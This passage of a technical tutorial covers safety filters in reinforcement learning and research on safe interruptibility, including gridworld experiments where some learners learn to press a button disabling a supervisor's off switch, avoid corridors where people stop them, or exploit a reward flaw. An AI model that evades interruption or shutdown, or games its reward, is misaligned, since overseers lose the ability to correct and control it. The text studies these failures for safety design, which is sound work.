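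Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one explores the safe range evenly but ignores what the policy has learned. If the policy has correctly learned to turn left but outputs a turn that is slightly too sharp, the robot may well turn right.

### The probability of an executed action

Having many executed actions exactly on the boundary is a problem for an on-policy learner that treats the filter as part of the policy, because the learner needs the probability of the action the robot executed. In the corridor, the robot executes a turn of exactly 0.5 on 69% of steps. Raising the policy's mean increases this percentage because more proposed turns then exceed 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability of executing 0.5 with respect to the mean is about +1.02.

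Ordinary code instead puts 0.5 into the formula for the normal distribution's log density, whose derivative with respect to the mean is $(0.5 - 0.75)/0.5^2 = -1$. An update meant to make the turn of 0.5 more common would therefore lower the mean. The sign is wrong because the formula describes a policy without a filter.

Masking avoids the problem because the masked policy is an ordinary probability distribution over safe actions, without probability piled up on particular actions, so an on-policy update can use its probabilities directly. Rescaling is equally simple to handle. The learner records the action before rescaling, together with its original probability, and treats the rescaling as part of the environment. Recording the rescaled action would be wrong because rescaling changes every action, including those that were already safe, so that a proposal of 0.3, for example, becomes a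 turn of 0.05.

The drawback of masking is that it needs the whole safe set before the policy acts, whereas replacement and projection need only to check one proposed action and find one safe alternative. If the filter can verify only one or two actions in each state, a masked policy has almost no choice of actions and cannot learn much.

### Four ways to record a changed action

Suppose the policy proposes a turn of 0.9, projection changes it to 0.5, the step earns a reward of 2, and the penalty is 1. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four learning tuples, or ways to record this step.

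| Learning tuple | Record of the step |
|---|---|
| Naive | Action 0.9, reward 2 |
| Adaption penalty | Action 0.9, reward 1 |
| Safe action | Action 0.5, reward 2 |
| Both | Two records: action 0.9 with reward 1, and action 0.5 with reward 2 |

The next state is the same in every record because the robot reached it by turning at 0.5. When the proposal is safe, all four tuples are identical. The penalty can be constant or grow with the size of the correction.

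The naive tuple puts the filter into the environment. From the learner's side, the chance of reaching the next state $s'$ is then

$$T_\varphi(s' \mid s, a) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \sum_b \pi_r(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, b) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ describes the environment without a filter and $\pi_r$ gives the probability of each replacement action. This is an ordinary Markov decision process that happens to be safe, so both PPO and Q-learning can learn in it. Every unsafe proposal gets the value of its replacement. Q-learning can therefore take its maximum over all proposals without restricting it to the safe ones, since the unsafe proposals now have values that come from data.

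The safe action tuple suits an off-policy critic. Using it in an on-policy update that still relies on the unfiltered probabilities causes the same bias as at the doorway, and the size of the bias depends on how far the filter moves the action. Suppose every turn in the corridor earns the same return of 1, so the policy has nothing to learn. The average update to the mean is zero if the learner records proposals, but if it records executed actions, the average is about −1.4 with projection and −2.8 with random replacement.

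Engineers have not agreed on a single practice. Of the eight general-purpose projection methods in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, four use the adaption penalty, three use the naive tuple and one uses the safe action tuple.

### Policy updates through a projection

Off-policy methods such as TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, adjust the policy by following the slope of the critic. If the critic learned from executed actions and a projection $P$ stands between the policy and the motors, the chain rule gives three factors:

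$$\nabla_\theta J \;\propto\; \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_u P(u)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a), \qquad u = \pi_\theta(s),\;\; a = P(u).$$

Suppose the policy proposes 0.9, the robot executes 0.5, and the critic's slope at 0.5 is +2 because sharper turns save time. A small change to the proposal leaves the executed action at 0.5, so the middle factor and the correct update are both zero. If the code leaves out the middle factor, the update is +2 and raises the proposal. The robot still executes 0.5, where the slope is still +2, so the proposal keeps rising towards the limit of 3. The robot's behaviour in that state does not change, so the training record does not show the drift. The drift can become visible in neighbouring states, where the network's outputs also shift, or when someone switches the filter off.

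Gros and colleagues point out that projection keeps each action safe by construction, but does not guarantee that the projected policy is the best safe one if the learning method ignores the projection. How much reward is lost depends on the problem, and they do not measure it. Q-learning on proposals does not need the middle factor, because it compares values and never differentiates through the action.

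In this example, the corrected gradient is zero everywhere beyond the boundary, so it can leave a proposal outside the safe range. A penalty on the squared size of the correction moves the proposal back toward that range. At a proposal of 0.9, the correction is 0.4, so the penalty pushes the proposal down with a slope of 0.8 times the penalty's weight.

### The benchmark of the four learning tuples

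Krasowski and colleagues tested these combinations on an inverted pendulum (two state variables, one action) and on a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane (six state variables, two actions). They trained five learners: TD3, SAC, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and two versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor, and all the filtered runs stayed safe.

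The methods differ more clearly on the quadrotor. The table gives the mean reward of the trained policies over 30 evaluation episodes, with the filter still on. Values closer to zero are better. The percentage in brackets is the intervention rate, the share of steps on which the filter changed the action. Replacement here means swapping an unsafe action for a random safe one.

| Learner and filter | Naive | Adaption penalty | Safe action | Both |
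|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO continuous, projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) | −0.39 (57%) |
| PPO continuous, replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO discrete, projection | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.35 (16%) |
| PPO discrete, replacement | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.21 (28%) |
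| TD3, replacement | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC, projection | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.20 (49%) |
| SAC, replacement | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |
| DQN, projection | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| DQN, replacement | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |

The adaption penalty did best on average over the five learners, at −0.21 with projection and −0.16 with replacement. It also lowered the intervention rate in most rows where that rate was otherwise high, most clearly for discrete PPO with projection, where interventions fell from 46% of steps to 2%. The choice of tuple made little difference for TD3 and SAC.

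Krasowski and colleagues conclude from training curves averaged over all five learners that recording the safe action helps with projection but hurts with replacement. They suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the recorded action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. The corridor example is consistent with this, since its bias was twice as large with replacement.

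Recording the safe action hurt PPO with both projection and replacement. Discrete PPO with replacement fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and its intervention rate rose from 2% to 82%. The gain with projection came from TD3 and DQN. With replacement, the three off-policy learners averaged −0.13 whether they recorded the proposed action or the safe one. Whether the learner was on-policy therefore mattered more than the kind of filter. This fits Krasowski and colleagues' advice to use the adaption penalty where possible and to record the safe action only with off-policy methods.

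Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Continuous PPO with projection scored −0.31 with the naive tuple and −0.33 with the penalty, but the standard deviations were 0.10 and 0.07. It is also unclear which replacement strategy works best. With the naive tuple, the failsafe controller did better than random replacement for continuous PPO (−0.27 against −0.39) but worse for discrete PPO (−0.34 against −0.13).

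Masking performed worse with PPO than expected from its theoretical fit with on-policy learning. It scored −0.43 with continuous PPO and −0.25 with discrete PPO, compared with −0.28 and −0.11 for replacement with a penalty. With TD3 it scored −0.16, slightly better than every TD3 entry in the table. The box-shaped safe range may partly explain the results for the continuous learners, because it excludes safe actions that the other filters allow.

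Both tasks have few dimensions, and the researchers computed the safe set before training. The comparison is fair because every filter uses the same set, but computing it this way becomes impractical for systems with many more state variables. The penalty also needed little tuning in these tasks, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other environments it may need careful tuning or fail altogether, for example if the learner learns to avoid penalties without doing the task.

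### Storing both actions

An off-policy learner can keep the proposal and the executed action together in its replay buffer and decide later which to use. Kushwaha and Biron do this with SAC. Each transition in their buffer contains both, and the critic trains on the executed one. The target for the critic goes through the filter as well:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s', P(\tilde a')\big) - \alpha \log \pi(\tilde a' \mid s')\Big], \qquad \tilde a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

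The algorithm draws a new proposal $\tilde a'$ for the next state, filters it, and takes the lower of two critics' value estimates for the filtered action. The critics therefore learn the value of the policy and filter together. The algorithm still computes the entropy bonus from the proposal, which has an ordinary probability density even when many executed actions lie exactly on the boundary.

The policy update is less consistent because it scores the unfiltered proposal, $Q(s, \tilde a)$, although the critic has learned only from filtered actions. The critic therefore has to extrapolate for proposals well outside the safe set. Kushwaha and Biron add a penalty that is zero for proposals that satisfy the barrier condition and grows with the square of the violation. The penalty pulls the policy back to where the critic has data, but how well it works depends on its weight.

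None of these updates uses the stored proposal, since the policy update draws a new one. But storing it takes little space, and an engineer can use the proposed and executed actions together to measure how often and how strongly the filter intervened, or to rebuild any of the four tuples from the same data.

The filter in this design has no exact model of the robot. Kushwaha and Biron fit a linear model to 10,000 transitions from random actions, after adding nonlinear features to the state (a technique called Koopman lifting). They then tighten the barrier condition by a margin $\rho$, set at the 95th percentile of the model's error on separate data:

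$$h(\hat s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t) + \rho .$$

If no available action meets the condition, the filter relaxes the condition just enough for one to meet it. This relaxation is called slack, and the safety guarantee does not hold on any step that uses it.

The results depended on the quality of the model in their tests, which used three seeds per method. On two tasks with a pole balanced on a cart, where the cart had to stay within 0.2 metres of the centre, the margin was 0.0009. The final policies never broke the limit and earned about the same return as plain SAC, which broke it on 23% and 35% of steps. On a simulated two-legged walker with a speed limit, the margin was 0.70 because foot contacts are hard for a linear model to predict. The filtered policy still broke the limit on 37% of steps, while SAC with a Lagrange multiplier broke it on 3% and earned a slightly higher return.

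Judging by Kushwaha and Biron's numbers, the condition becomes very hard to meet once the walker is far over the limit, although they say it becomes trivial. In its worst reported state, the walker exceeds the limit by 7.8 units of speed. With $\eta = 0.9$, the condition requires the predicted excess to fall to about 0.08 in a single step. The motors are very unlikely to achieve that, so the filter has to use slack.

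In a single run, a stricter filter ($\eta = 0.7$) overrode the policy on 85% of steps, and the average return was about 26, compared with 2,607 with $\eta = 0.9$. The violation rate was only 6.7%, but largely because the walker had hardly learned to walk.

### Filtering during training

The alternative is to train without a filter and add one when the robot is deployed. The filter then makes corrections that were absent from the policy's training. The policy may repeatedly push the robot against a constraint while the filter pushes it back, causing jerky oscillations called chattering.

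Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the alternatives by training PPO on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor drone, with five seeds per setting. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight that reached slightly beyond the allowed area, so perfect tracking would have broken the constraints. The filter used model predictive control and planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. In the full version of their method, the filter corrects actions during training, each correction reduces the reward by $\alpha$ times the correction's squared size, and every episode starts from a state that the filter can verify. The recorded action was always the one PPO proposed.

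Plain training broke a constraint on 82.8% of steps, and the full method on 0.22%. The full method's remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the constraints inside the filter so that it could always find a solution. When both policies were tested with the filter on, the full method with $\alpha = 1$ earned a return of 214.1 out of a possible 250, compared with 200.2 for plain training. It also changed its motor commands less than half as abruptly.

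Adding a simple penalty for breaking constraints, with no filter in training, closed most of the gap in return and reached 210.3, but that policy still broke constraints on 67% of its training steps. The main reason to filter during training is therefore to avoid accidents, more than to improve the final policy. Results were similar on the real drone with policies trained in simulation. Plain training scored 263.5 out of 375, compared with 311.7 with a constraint penalty and 316.1 with the full method.

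Filtering also takes computing time. A training step in the main simulation took 11.6 milliseconds with the full method at $\alpha = 1$ and 2.3 milliseconds without it. However, the learner passed a return of 200 after 2.5 times fewer interactions than with plain training. The extra computation is usually worthwhile on a physical robot, where each interaction takes real time and may break something, but it may not be in a fast simulator where crashes have no consequences.

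### Dependence on the filter, and how to test for it

A policy that trains with a filter can come to rely on it, like the doorway policy that kept proposing to go fast. It also never visits states outside the filter's limits, so it gets no practice recovering from them. The training record can still look excellent, because it contains only the results of the executed actions.

The test is to run the trained policy in simulation with the filter off, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did for each of their policies. In the table, $\alpha$ is again the weight of the correction penalty.

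| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best constraint penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy at $\alpha = 1$ had the highest return with the filter on, but lost 85% of that return when the filter was turned off. This drop could not be predicted from its return with the filter on. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 lowered the return with the filter on by 3.4 points but preserved the average return when the filter was turned off. However, the standard deviation was 50.0 without the filter and 14.0 with it, so some flights still went badly. At $\alpha = 100$, the results varied less, but the policy was more cautious.

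An evaluator needs to count constraint violations as well as measure return, from the same starting states with the filter on and off. All these policies broke constraints with the filter off, although fewer times as the penalty grew. Policies trained without a filter earned a higher return with it off than on, presumably because they could follow the figure-eight into the forbidden area.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not consider dependence on the filter a problem if the filter stays on in deployment, and they advise against ever removing it. That is sensible for a filter with a sound model and reliable sensors. Without these, a filter can fail even while it is on, as it did with the walker, where it ran throughout but could not enforce the limit. A policy that acts safely on its own gives some protection when the filter fails, so the test is worth running even if nobody plans to remove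 the filter.

A low intervention rate is an easier sign of independence to check, because an engineer can read it from the training log, but it can mislead. On the cart tracking task, Kushwaha and Biron's filter ended up changing about one action in 5,000, which suggests that the policy had learned the limit. In a single run on the walker with $\eta = 0.5$, the policy broke the speed limit on 84.5% of steps. The intervention rate was still only 6.2%, because the filter's condition was usually impossible to meet. Interpreting the intervention rate therefore also requires the violation rate and the share of steps that needed slack.

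Masked policies also need the filter-off test, because a mask doesn't change any preference the policy has for an unsafe action. A penalty on corrections cannot remove that preference, because a masked policy never proposes an action that needs correcting. Krasowski and colleagues suggest studying whether it helps to tell the learner how much of its action range the mask has removed, which could serve the same purpose as the adaption penalty does for the other filters.

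## What agents learn from being interrupted

A safety filter applies the same rule every time and can stay on after training. A person who overrides a robot steps in irregularly, often for reasons the robot's sensors do not detect, and may be absent once the robot is in use. A robot can reasonably learn that a permanent filter slows it down in doorways, but if it learns that people stop it in a certain corridor, it may take another route where nobody can stop it.

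In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from the shutdowns will stay indoors, although its designer considers the outdoor work more important. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is right for the task and look for learning algorithms that interruptions do not steer away from that task.

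### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. The agent has a base policy $\pi$, which it is learning, and an interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as stopping all motion. If $I(s)$ is the chance that state $s$ calls for an interruption, the agent acts according to

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

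If someone presses the button at time $t$, the agent obeys with probability $\theta_t$. The target policy is $\pi$, and the behaviour policy is the mixture $\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)$.

The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a schedule that raises $\theta_t$ to 1 while the value of the base policy approaches the best possible value in the task without interruptions. In the long run, the agent obeys practically every interruption, but its own policy acts as if nobody will interrupt it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that it is easy to install an off switch but hard to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

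A two-state example from Orseau and Armstrong shows how a learner can fail to meet this definition. In state 1, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, $a$ gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing $a$ is worth 2 without interruptions, and always choosing $b$ is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed on at least half of the visits to state 2, choosing $a$ is worth at most 1.75. The policy with the highest return under interruption therefore stays in state 1, where no interruptions occur.

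Q-learning avoids this mistake because its target uses the highest-valued next action, whether or not the agent takes it. An interruption in state 2 changes which action the agent executes, and so which table entry it updates, but the value of $a$ in state 2 remains correct. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite environment where the agent can reach any state from any other, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

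An agent that always obeys interruptions may never try some actions. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions makes the agent explore with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$-th visit to a state and obey with probability $1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose both constants are 1, there are four actions, and a person tries to interrupt on every visit. The agent then tries a given action on visit $n$ with probability at least $1/(4n)$. These probabilities add up to infinity, as the proof requires, but slowly. On average, the agent is guaranteed to try the action only about 2.4 times in the first 10,000 visits and 3.6 times in the first million.

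On its 100th visit to a state, the agent still ignores one interruption in ten. That may be acceptable in a warehouse simulation, but not for a robot moving towards a worker. Making the robot always obey gives up the guarantee, unless it tries the same actions during ordinary exploration at other times. Orseau and Armstrong do not settle whether the probability of obeying could rise faster.

Sarsa fails because its target uses the next action the agent actually takes, including forced actions. In the two-state example, it learns that state 2 is bad and stays in state 1. Safe-Sarsa, the modified version, differs only in that it computes the target with a next action drawn from the base policy, even if the agent then executes a different one. Under the same exploration conditions, this change makes it safely interruptible.

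### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested the idea with neural networks. In its off-switch task, an agent walks through a small warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a cell where, half the time, a supervisor holds it in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by making a short detour to step on a button, but a safely interruptible agent does not do this.

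Leike and colleagues found that A2C, an on-policy method much like PPO without the clip, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an extended form of Q-learning with a neural network, did not. They trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The two algorithms differ in much more than their use of old data, so this comparison alone does not show why they behaved differently.

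The whisky task gives a cleaner comparison. On the way to a gold coin worth 50 points, the agent can drink whisky for 5 points, after which it takes a random action 90% of the time. Here the agent should account for how the whisky changes its actions and avoid it. Standard Rainbow drank the whisky, while the same algorithm with a Sarsa target learned to walk around it.

Leike and colleagues attribute both results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. In the whisky task, as at the edge of the cliff, Q-learning ignores the random steps, while Sarsa takes them into account. Q-learning therefore treats drinking the whisky as a gain of 5 points with no downside.

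Two details of the implementation complicate this explanation. Rainbow ignored the off switch only after the researchers changed their code to record the executed action, "up", instead of the proposed action, "left". They also switched off a standard part of Rainbow, the multi-step return. With three-step returns, the target is

$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \max_b Q(s_{t+3}, b),$$

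and the second and third rewards depend on actions that the agent really executed. Leike and colleagues note that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky with this setting. An engineer who turns on multi-step returns to speed up learning may therefore also change how the agent responds to interruptions.

### The next action in the target

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, reject the explanation in terms of on-policy and off-policy learning. They extend the Markov decision process to a modified-action Markov decision process by adding a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. The model covers masks, human interruptions, broken motors and the whisky. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy,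 it also covers a supervisor who inspects the network before letting the agent act.

Three of the algorithms they compare record the executed action and use the target $y = r + \gamma\,Q(s', a')$. They differ only in the next action $a'$:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the policy $\pi$, without the override.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent executes, which follows $P_A$.

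Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor five steps from a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. If it walks on without being stopped, it earns 45 points. On half of its visits, a supervisor stops it for the remaining 90 steps, and it loses 90 points. Pressing a button on the way would prevent the stop but add 4 steps. With no discounting and no exploration, the learners value the corridor as follows.

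| Learner | Value of reaching the corridor | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed action recorded | 45 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | 45 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | −22.5 | Yes |
| Q-learning, proposed action recorded | −22.5 | Yes |

The first two learners would pay 4 points for nothing by pressing the button. For the other two, pressing it turns −22.5 into 41.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the best policy for the environment without overrides. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at every later step but not at the current one, because its table stores the value of each action assuming that the action is executed. It will therefore avoid a corridor where supervisors stop it, but once there it still proposes the action that they override.

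Empirical Sarsa may also have no policy to converge to. Suppose waiting is the best action as long as the agent sometimes does something else, but a supervisor replaces it with a low-reward action if the agent always waits. While the policy mixes its actions, waiting has the highest value, so the learner shifts towards always waiting. The supervisor then steps in, the value of waiting falls below that of another action, and the learner shifts back. Langlois and Everitt construct such a case, in which no policy always picks an action with the highest value under that policy.

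Methods that maximise total reward directly, such as evolution strategies, take account of overrides at the current step as well as later ones.

The researchers then ran the two gridworld tasks with tables of values instead of neural networks. The results table shows the policies after $10^8$ training steps.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
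| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The learning curves cover 15 runs of each algorithm, though the paper's appendix gives 10 runs of $10^7$ steps, with the same behaviour in every run. To make both tasks easier to analyse, Langlois and Everitt added a cell to the off-switch task so that an interruption depends only on the agent's position, and shrank the whisky grid to four cells by two. A randomly moving agent would soon find the gold on such a small grid, so they biased the random moves away from it. When a drunk agent tries to go right, it moves right on only 19% of its steps and left on 36%.

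To pass the off-switch test, a learner must ignore changes to its actions, but to pass the whisky test, it must anticipate them. An agent that applies the same rule to all overrides cannot do both, which is why each algorithm passes one test and fails the other.

Whether Virtual Sarsa disproves the earlier explanation depends on what "on-policy" means. Langlois and Everitt call the algorithm on-policy because it draws the next action from the current policy. Orseau and Armstrong, who call the same algorithm Safe-Sarsa, present it as a use of off-policy learning, and in a sense it is, since a supervisor chose some of the recorded actions. How the code chooses the next action matters more than the label, and an engineer can check that directly.

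### Recording the proposal turns the override into part of the environment

The last row of the corridor table shows the practical lesson of this work. The naive learning tuple records the action the agent proposed, which makes a supervisor part of the environment, just as it does a safety filter. Q-learning then learns that proposing "forward" leads to a long stop half the time, so pressing the button becomes worthwhile.

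The naive tuple, which records the action the agent proposed rather than the one executed, is a sound choice for safety filters, but with human interruptions it can teach the agent to avoid its supervisors. It does help in the whisky task, where Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would learn to leave the whisky alone if it recorded its proposed actions. An agent can therefore pass both tests if its designer records executed actions in the off-switch task and proposed actions in the whisky task.

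A real system needs to store both the action the agent proposed and the action that was executed, along with the reason for any difference. An off-policy learner can then use the executed action when a person intervened and the proposed action when a motor slipped. This works only if the override depends on just the current state and what the policy does there. If a supervisor steps in because of how the policy would act in other states, the same proposal in the same state will have different results as the policy changes, so no fixed environment can describe those results.

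For its target, SAC draws the next action from the policy, like Virtual Sarsa, so it ignores overrides when it records executed actions. Kushwaha and Biron's design passes that next action through the safety filter first, so their learner accounts for the filter at later steps. This is right for a filter that will always be on. If the overrides come from a person who will be absent after training, the next action should be left unfiltered, and nobody can compute what the person would have done in every stored state anyway.

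Ignoring overrides can also reduce an agent's reward, as it does in another task by Langlois and Everitt. The agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it in reality. In either, it can complete the job or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. If its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation, a supervisor aborts the real job, for a reward of −3. In all 100 runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real job with a policy that exploited the flaw, and the supervisor repeatedly aborted it, though completing the job properly would have earned 2. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there for 1 point.

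Langlois and Everitt say the low-scoring behaviour is arguably preferable, because it lets the overseer see that the reward is wrong. That is a good argument during development, when someone is watching and can fix the reward. It is harder to accept a robot that keeps proposing the same dangerous action if a tired operator has to catch it every time. If an override means that the action itself was bad, the designer should penalise the action, so that the agent has a reason to avoid it even when nobody is there.

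### How far the proofs reach

The convergence proofs assume that the agent stores its values in a table and executes every action in every state infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt point out that ordinary random exploration does not guarantee this when a supervisor can override the action it selects. If a supervisor always stops the robot at the edge of a loading dock, the value of "forward" there stays untrained, as the value of "fast" did at the filtered doorway. A neural network may then overrate "forward" by generalizing from similar places where it was probably fine.

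Strictly speaking, the altered off-switch task also violates this condition, because the supervisor overrides every action the agent chooses in the added cell. This did no visible harm, because the agent still moved on freely from the preceding cell half the time and could learn the value of doing so.

Virtual Sarsa was less stable than its row in the table suggests. Near the end of training, its average probability of disabling the off switch rose, and individual runs moved back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate probably caused this. They used a fixed rate because the decreasing rates in their proofs made learning extremely slow in this task.

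Neither paper establishes how policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, respond to interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions in which the override favoured actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE behaved differently from all the other algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work. PPO usually computes an action's advantage from the rewards over many later steps, so later overrides affect its updates. A2C, which does the same over five steps, learned to press the button.

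Langlois and Everitt also use causal diagrams to identify which algorithms have an incentive to avoid overrides. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, casts doubt on this kind of analysis because people can interpret the same diagram differently and reach different conclusions. The criticism does not affect the results above, since the convergence proofs and experiments do not rely on the diagrams.

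### Interruptions among several learners

Even Q-learning can adapt to interruptions when several agents learn at once. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob, in the car behind, never interrupts his own car, but it learns to follow closely. Adam is then afraid to brake, although he still can, so Bob's car reaches its destination sooner.

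With several learners there may be no single best policy to converge to, so the paper changes the definition. It requires that the agents keep exploring and that each update not depend on how often people interrupt, given the current values, state and actions. Q-learning meets the second requirement if every agent sees what all the others did. If each agent sees only its own actions, interruptions to the other agents look like part of the environment, and the agent adapts to them.

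El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by removing interrupted observations from the training data, which requires a signal to the agents whenever an interruption happens. They prove that the remaining data has the same transition probabilities as data without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. The two papers probably differ because they consider removing different data. If a person stops the robot only when it is about to drop a box, deleting those whole trips removes the robot's worst work and makes carrying boxes look easier than it is. Deleting only the steps that the person controlled leaves the robot's own mistakes in the data.

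### Human corrections as training data

In the gridworlds, an interruption replaces the agent's action with a useless one. In practice, the person who takes over often demonstrates what the agent should have done, and an off-policy learner can train on the demonstration.

Early work with deep reinforcement learning used people mainly to block actions. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block catastrophic actions. A classifier trained to imitate the person then took over. The classifier prevented every catastrophe when the dangerous situations were simple, but only reduced their number when the situations were more complex. Langlois and Everitt cite the experiment as a case where the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the classifier. Safe interruptibility is meant to prevent this kind of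 adaptation.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained real robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a circuit board. An operator watched the arm and took control when it got into trouble. The system stored the operator's actions in a replay buffer and trained an off-policy learner on them. On most tasks, the arms reached near-perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often and finished 1.8 times as fast as arms trained by imitation learning, which copies human actions without using a reward.

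This system gives extra weight to corrections. It keeps one buffer for demonstrations and another for everything that happens in training, and draws half of every batch from each buffer. The operator's corrections go into both buffers, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. If the first buffer holds 2,500 transitions and the second holds 20,000, a correction is about nine times as likely to appear in a batch as one of the robot's own transitions.

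The next action in the target matters here as well. In the off-switch task, a learner that counts interruptions tries to avoid them because they reduce its reward, but a helpful operator adds reward, so a learner that counts the help may come to seek it. Suppose the arm holds a card at a bad angle. Its own policy would succeed from there 20% of the time, but the operator always rescues it, and success is worth 1. A learner that uses the rewards that followed gives the bad angle a value of 1 and has no reason to avoid it, while one that draws the next action from its own policy should arrive at 0.2. That value rises as the policy picks up the operator's technique and succeeds more often from that angle.

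The learner can reach 0.2 only if its data includes the results of its own actions at that angle. If the operator always steps in at once, the buffer contains only the operator's successful moves, and the critic has to estimate the results of the robot's own moves without data. If the operator sometimes waits when the worst outcome is a dropped card, the buffer will also include the failures the critic needs. When a failure could injure someone, the operator has to step in every time, so data on those failures has to come from a simulator.

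## Enforcing a cost limit with fresh rollouts

Safety filters and human operators correct single actions, but a limit on total cost applies to whole episodes. To decide how strongly to discourage costly actions, the learner therefore needs an estimate of its current policy's expected total cost per episode. In on-policy learning, the average total cost of the latest rollouts is an unbiased estimate of this quantity, and computing it requires no importance ratios or critic.

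Fresh rollouts give a cost estimate for the policy before the update, but the updated policy's cost can't be estimated from its own rollouts until the next batch. Methods with a Lagrange multiplier correct any excess after it occurs. Trust-region methods try to predict the next policy's cost and shorten any step that would exceed the limit.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, the multiplier stands at 0.50 and its step size is 0.01. One iteration then goes as follows:

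1. The current policy runs for 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the algorithm records a reward and a cost at every step.
2. The algorithm averages the total cost of the episodes. The result is 40, which is 15 over the limit.
3. It adds 0.01 × 15 to the multiplier, which rises to 0.65.
4. It computes a reward advantage $A_r$ and a cost advantage $A_c$ for each transition, using two separate critics, and combines them into $(A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$.
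5. It makes the usual PPO passes over the batch with the combined advantage.
6. It throws the batch away.

Suppose driving fast through a doorway had a reward advantage of 1.0 and a cost advantage of 2.0. With the old multiplier, the combined advantage would have been 0, so PPO would have left the action's probability unchanged. With the new multiplier, it is −0.3/1.65, or about −0.18, so PPO makes the action less probable.

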